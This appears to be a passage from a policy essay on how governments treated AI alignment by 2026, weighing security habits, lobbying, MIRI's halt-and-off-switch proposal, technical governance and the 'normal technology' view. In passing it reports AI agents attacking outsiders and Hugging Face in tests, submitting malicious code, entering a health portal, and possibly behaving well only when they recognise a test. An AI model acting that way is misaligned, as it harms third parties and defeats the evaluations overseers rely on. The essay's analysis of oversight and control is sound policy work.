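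Something similar happened in 2026. On 9 September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Burnham faced questions about AI in Parliament that day and spoke of "risks to our national security". He made his much stronger appeal in November, days after the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Tom Ough of UnHerd, whom The Week also quotes, thought it had taken that attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

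But the shock of ChatGPT can't by itself explain the policies that followed, because governments responded to it differently. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month over its handling of personal data, while Britain responded with a summit on extreme risks. Ideas that researchers already had must account for some of the difference. Political scientists call a moment like this a *policy window*, when people with a proposal ready have an unusual chance to get it adopted. Critch had similarly urged researchers to prepare for demands on AI before governments made them. The shock and the framing may therefore both have been necessary for the British response.

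### Why they mostly tested for weapons

National security habits explain what governments chose to test. An official who has spent a career asking what an enemy could do with a weapon will naturally start with a model's capabilities. A government that had started from alignment would probably have tested propensities, or what a model tends to do, much earlier. Christiano's job description fits the security explanation particularly well.

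AISI's recruitment also fits a national security explanation. Some of its staff come from the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, interim director from 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In October 2026 the government gave AISI another £120 million and put £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

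In Europe, product safety practice had a similar influence. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 largely followed the pattern of EU rules for machinery and medical devices, with technical standards, documentation and recalls, so writing it didn't require a theory of alignment.

Security habits explain less well why AISI tests whether models sabotage research when no enemy is involved. Yet AISI published its first alignment evaluations in November 2025, soon after Beaumont's appointment. The subject may have seemed less strange to an intelligence official than one might expect, because intelligence agencies worry constantly about trusted insiders who secretly work against them, and a misaligned research assistant would be one. That concern could lead an official to take up alignment without having read Dafoe.

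### Why developers kept the last word

Company lobbying best explains why governments named misalignment but gave almost no one the power to stop a model because of it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's stricter bill, before Governor Newsom vetoed it. Trump cancelled the signing of his May 2026 order after technology figures lobbied overnight, even though the draft only set up a voluntary scheme. The American laws that passed let developers write most of their own rules, whereas Dafoe's framing would lead one to expect institutions that restrain them.

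Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Legislators also lacked an accepted standard for how aligned a model should be, and by autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for binding national rules. Companies were not hostile to public work on alignment. OpenAI helped fund AISI's Alignment Project, although a company can fund research into misalignment and still oppose a law that would let officials act on the results.

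These three explanations account for most of the record's main features and leave the framing a smaller role. The framing fits best where AISI made technical alignment research part of a government's work, but even that work depended on a few individuals. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team were starting a non-profit because "alignment is not on track". The organisation, now called Resolution, has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about four times the size of the Alignment Project. If officials had generally accepted alignment as a task for the state, they would have had a strong reason to keep those researchers, or at least to give a date for the next round of grants.

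### Halt first, align later

Some researchers think the framing reverses the relationship between alignment and governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on technical alignment for about two decades, then concluded that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time and turned to policy. It believes governance should stop the race to superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

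Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's governance team, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments should build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development around the world. Governments could then use it for a coordinated halt. Barnett and Scher also consider a US national project, light regulation much like today's, and a world in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They think all three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

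Later in 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, one-hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. People could keep using existing systems, including the surgery's assistant with any faults it had.

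The technical record gives this position considerable support. AISI's directors, Hubinger and the founders of Resolution have all doubted that safety research is ready for much more capable systems. If they are right, treating alignment as one policy issue among many could do harm, because ministers might fund some grants and believe they had dealt with the problem.

The political record is much less encouraging. A halt would require governments to stop a model, the step they have most clearly avoided. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. When Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence in September 2026, he said he did not want a ban on innovation. The next month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, according to ITPro's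 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A halt rests on the same principle, but Narayan had no power to enforce it.

Before a halt could end, somebody would also have to decide that researchers had solved alignment well enough, and would need the kind of evidence that safety cases still lack. Governments would therefore have to judge alignment under MIRI's plan too, but later and with more time to prepare. The plan is also closer to Dafoe's view than it first appears, because he had already suggested that safety might require extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. MIRI and Dafoe disagree mostly about urgency and about how much to expect from technical research in the meantime.

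### Technical tools for regulators

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) begins with what regulators cannot do. It defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support effective governance. It sorts the field's problems under six headings, which do not include alignment: assessment, access, verification, security, turning general goals into workable rules, and monitoring the wider AI industry.

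For example, a regulator might want proof that a company trained its model on the data it declared, or that a data centre was not secretly training a larger one. In the surgery, this might be a log that an outside inspector could trust even if the practice manager wanted to hide something. Governments would need such tools even if every model did exactly what its developer intended, because a developer can intend to break the law. That is a good reason not to organise all technical work for governance around alignment.

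Much of the record fits this view. Australia did not learn for about three months that an agent had entered a health portal, and METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its safeguards. In both cases the immediate problem was that outsiders couldn't see what had happened. Illinois's audits and Britain's interest in near-miss reports are attempts to fix this. When the AI Security Institute describes its work, it also puts understanding AI's capabilities and impacts first, followed by developing and testing ways to reduce the risks.

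But better measurement tools don't fix a model. After AISI found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders, someone still had to work out how to make it stop. The tools also depend to some extent on alignment research. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even an honest auditor with full access will reach the wrong conclusion about it.

The paper stays fairly close to the older framing. Ben Garfinkel and Robert Trager, who helped write it, appear in Dafoe's 2018 footnote, and his "technical landscape" already included knowledge that helps people govern AI. The paper narrows the technical agenda to problems that regulators face directly. A government could use this agenda while leaving technical alignment work entirely to companies, which is roughly what most governments have done.

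### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the view of AI that makes alignment seem important. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

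They also think it is wrong to rely mainly on making the model itself safe, because whether an action is harmful often depends on circumstances the model can't see. They would put more effort into cybersecurity, limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes, which work against a misaligned system as well as a criminal. The surgery's booking software, for instance, could refuse all bulk cancellations and keep a copy of the previous day's calendar, which would limit the damage whether the assistant, a hacker or a receptionist caused it.

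The events of July 2026 support them more than one might expect. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code that AISI's test agent had submitted, and ordinary security monitoring alerted the staff. In October, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many of those sites used. Fixing such flaws helps no matter who would have exploited them. ITPro reports that British officials have already used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

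The AI Security Institute's comparison of open and closed models also strengthens the case for resilience. The institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Criminals can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so even perfect alignment at the leading companies would give everyone else only a few months to prepare.

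The British government came close to this position in October 2026, when it said that AI's economic benefits depended on infrastructure, services and businesses being "resilient to cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats".

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on slow adoption. Hospitals and banks may take years to trust AI agents with important decisions, but the worst incidents of 2026 started inside AI companies and testing institutes, which adopt new models immediately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before customers could decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these incidents caused limited harm and that better-secured test environments would have prevented many of them. That may be true, but AISI's tests suggest that some newer models are also more prone to attack outsiders.

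Resilience can also shift costs onto the victims. A doctor's surgery, for example, could end up paying to protect itself from an AI agent whose maker had no duty to fix it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told ITPro that Britain's October proposals put no obligation on AI developers. She said even the duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services.

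This does not follow from treating AI as a normal technology, since Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Normal technologies such as medical devices are often heavily regulated. A government could apply the rules for medical devices to the surgery's assistant without mentioning misalignment, and it would still be doing more about the problem than most governments did in 2026.
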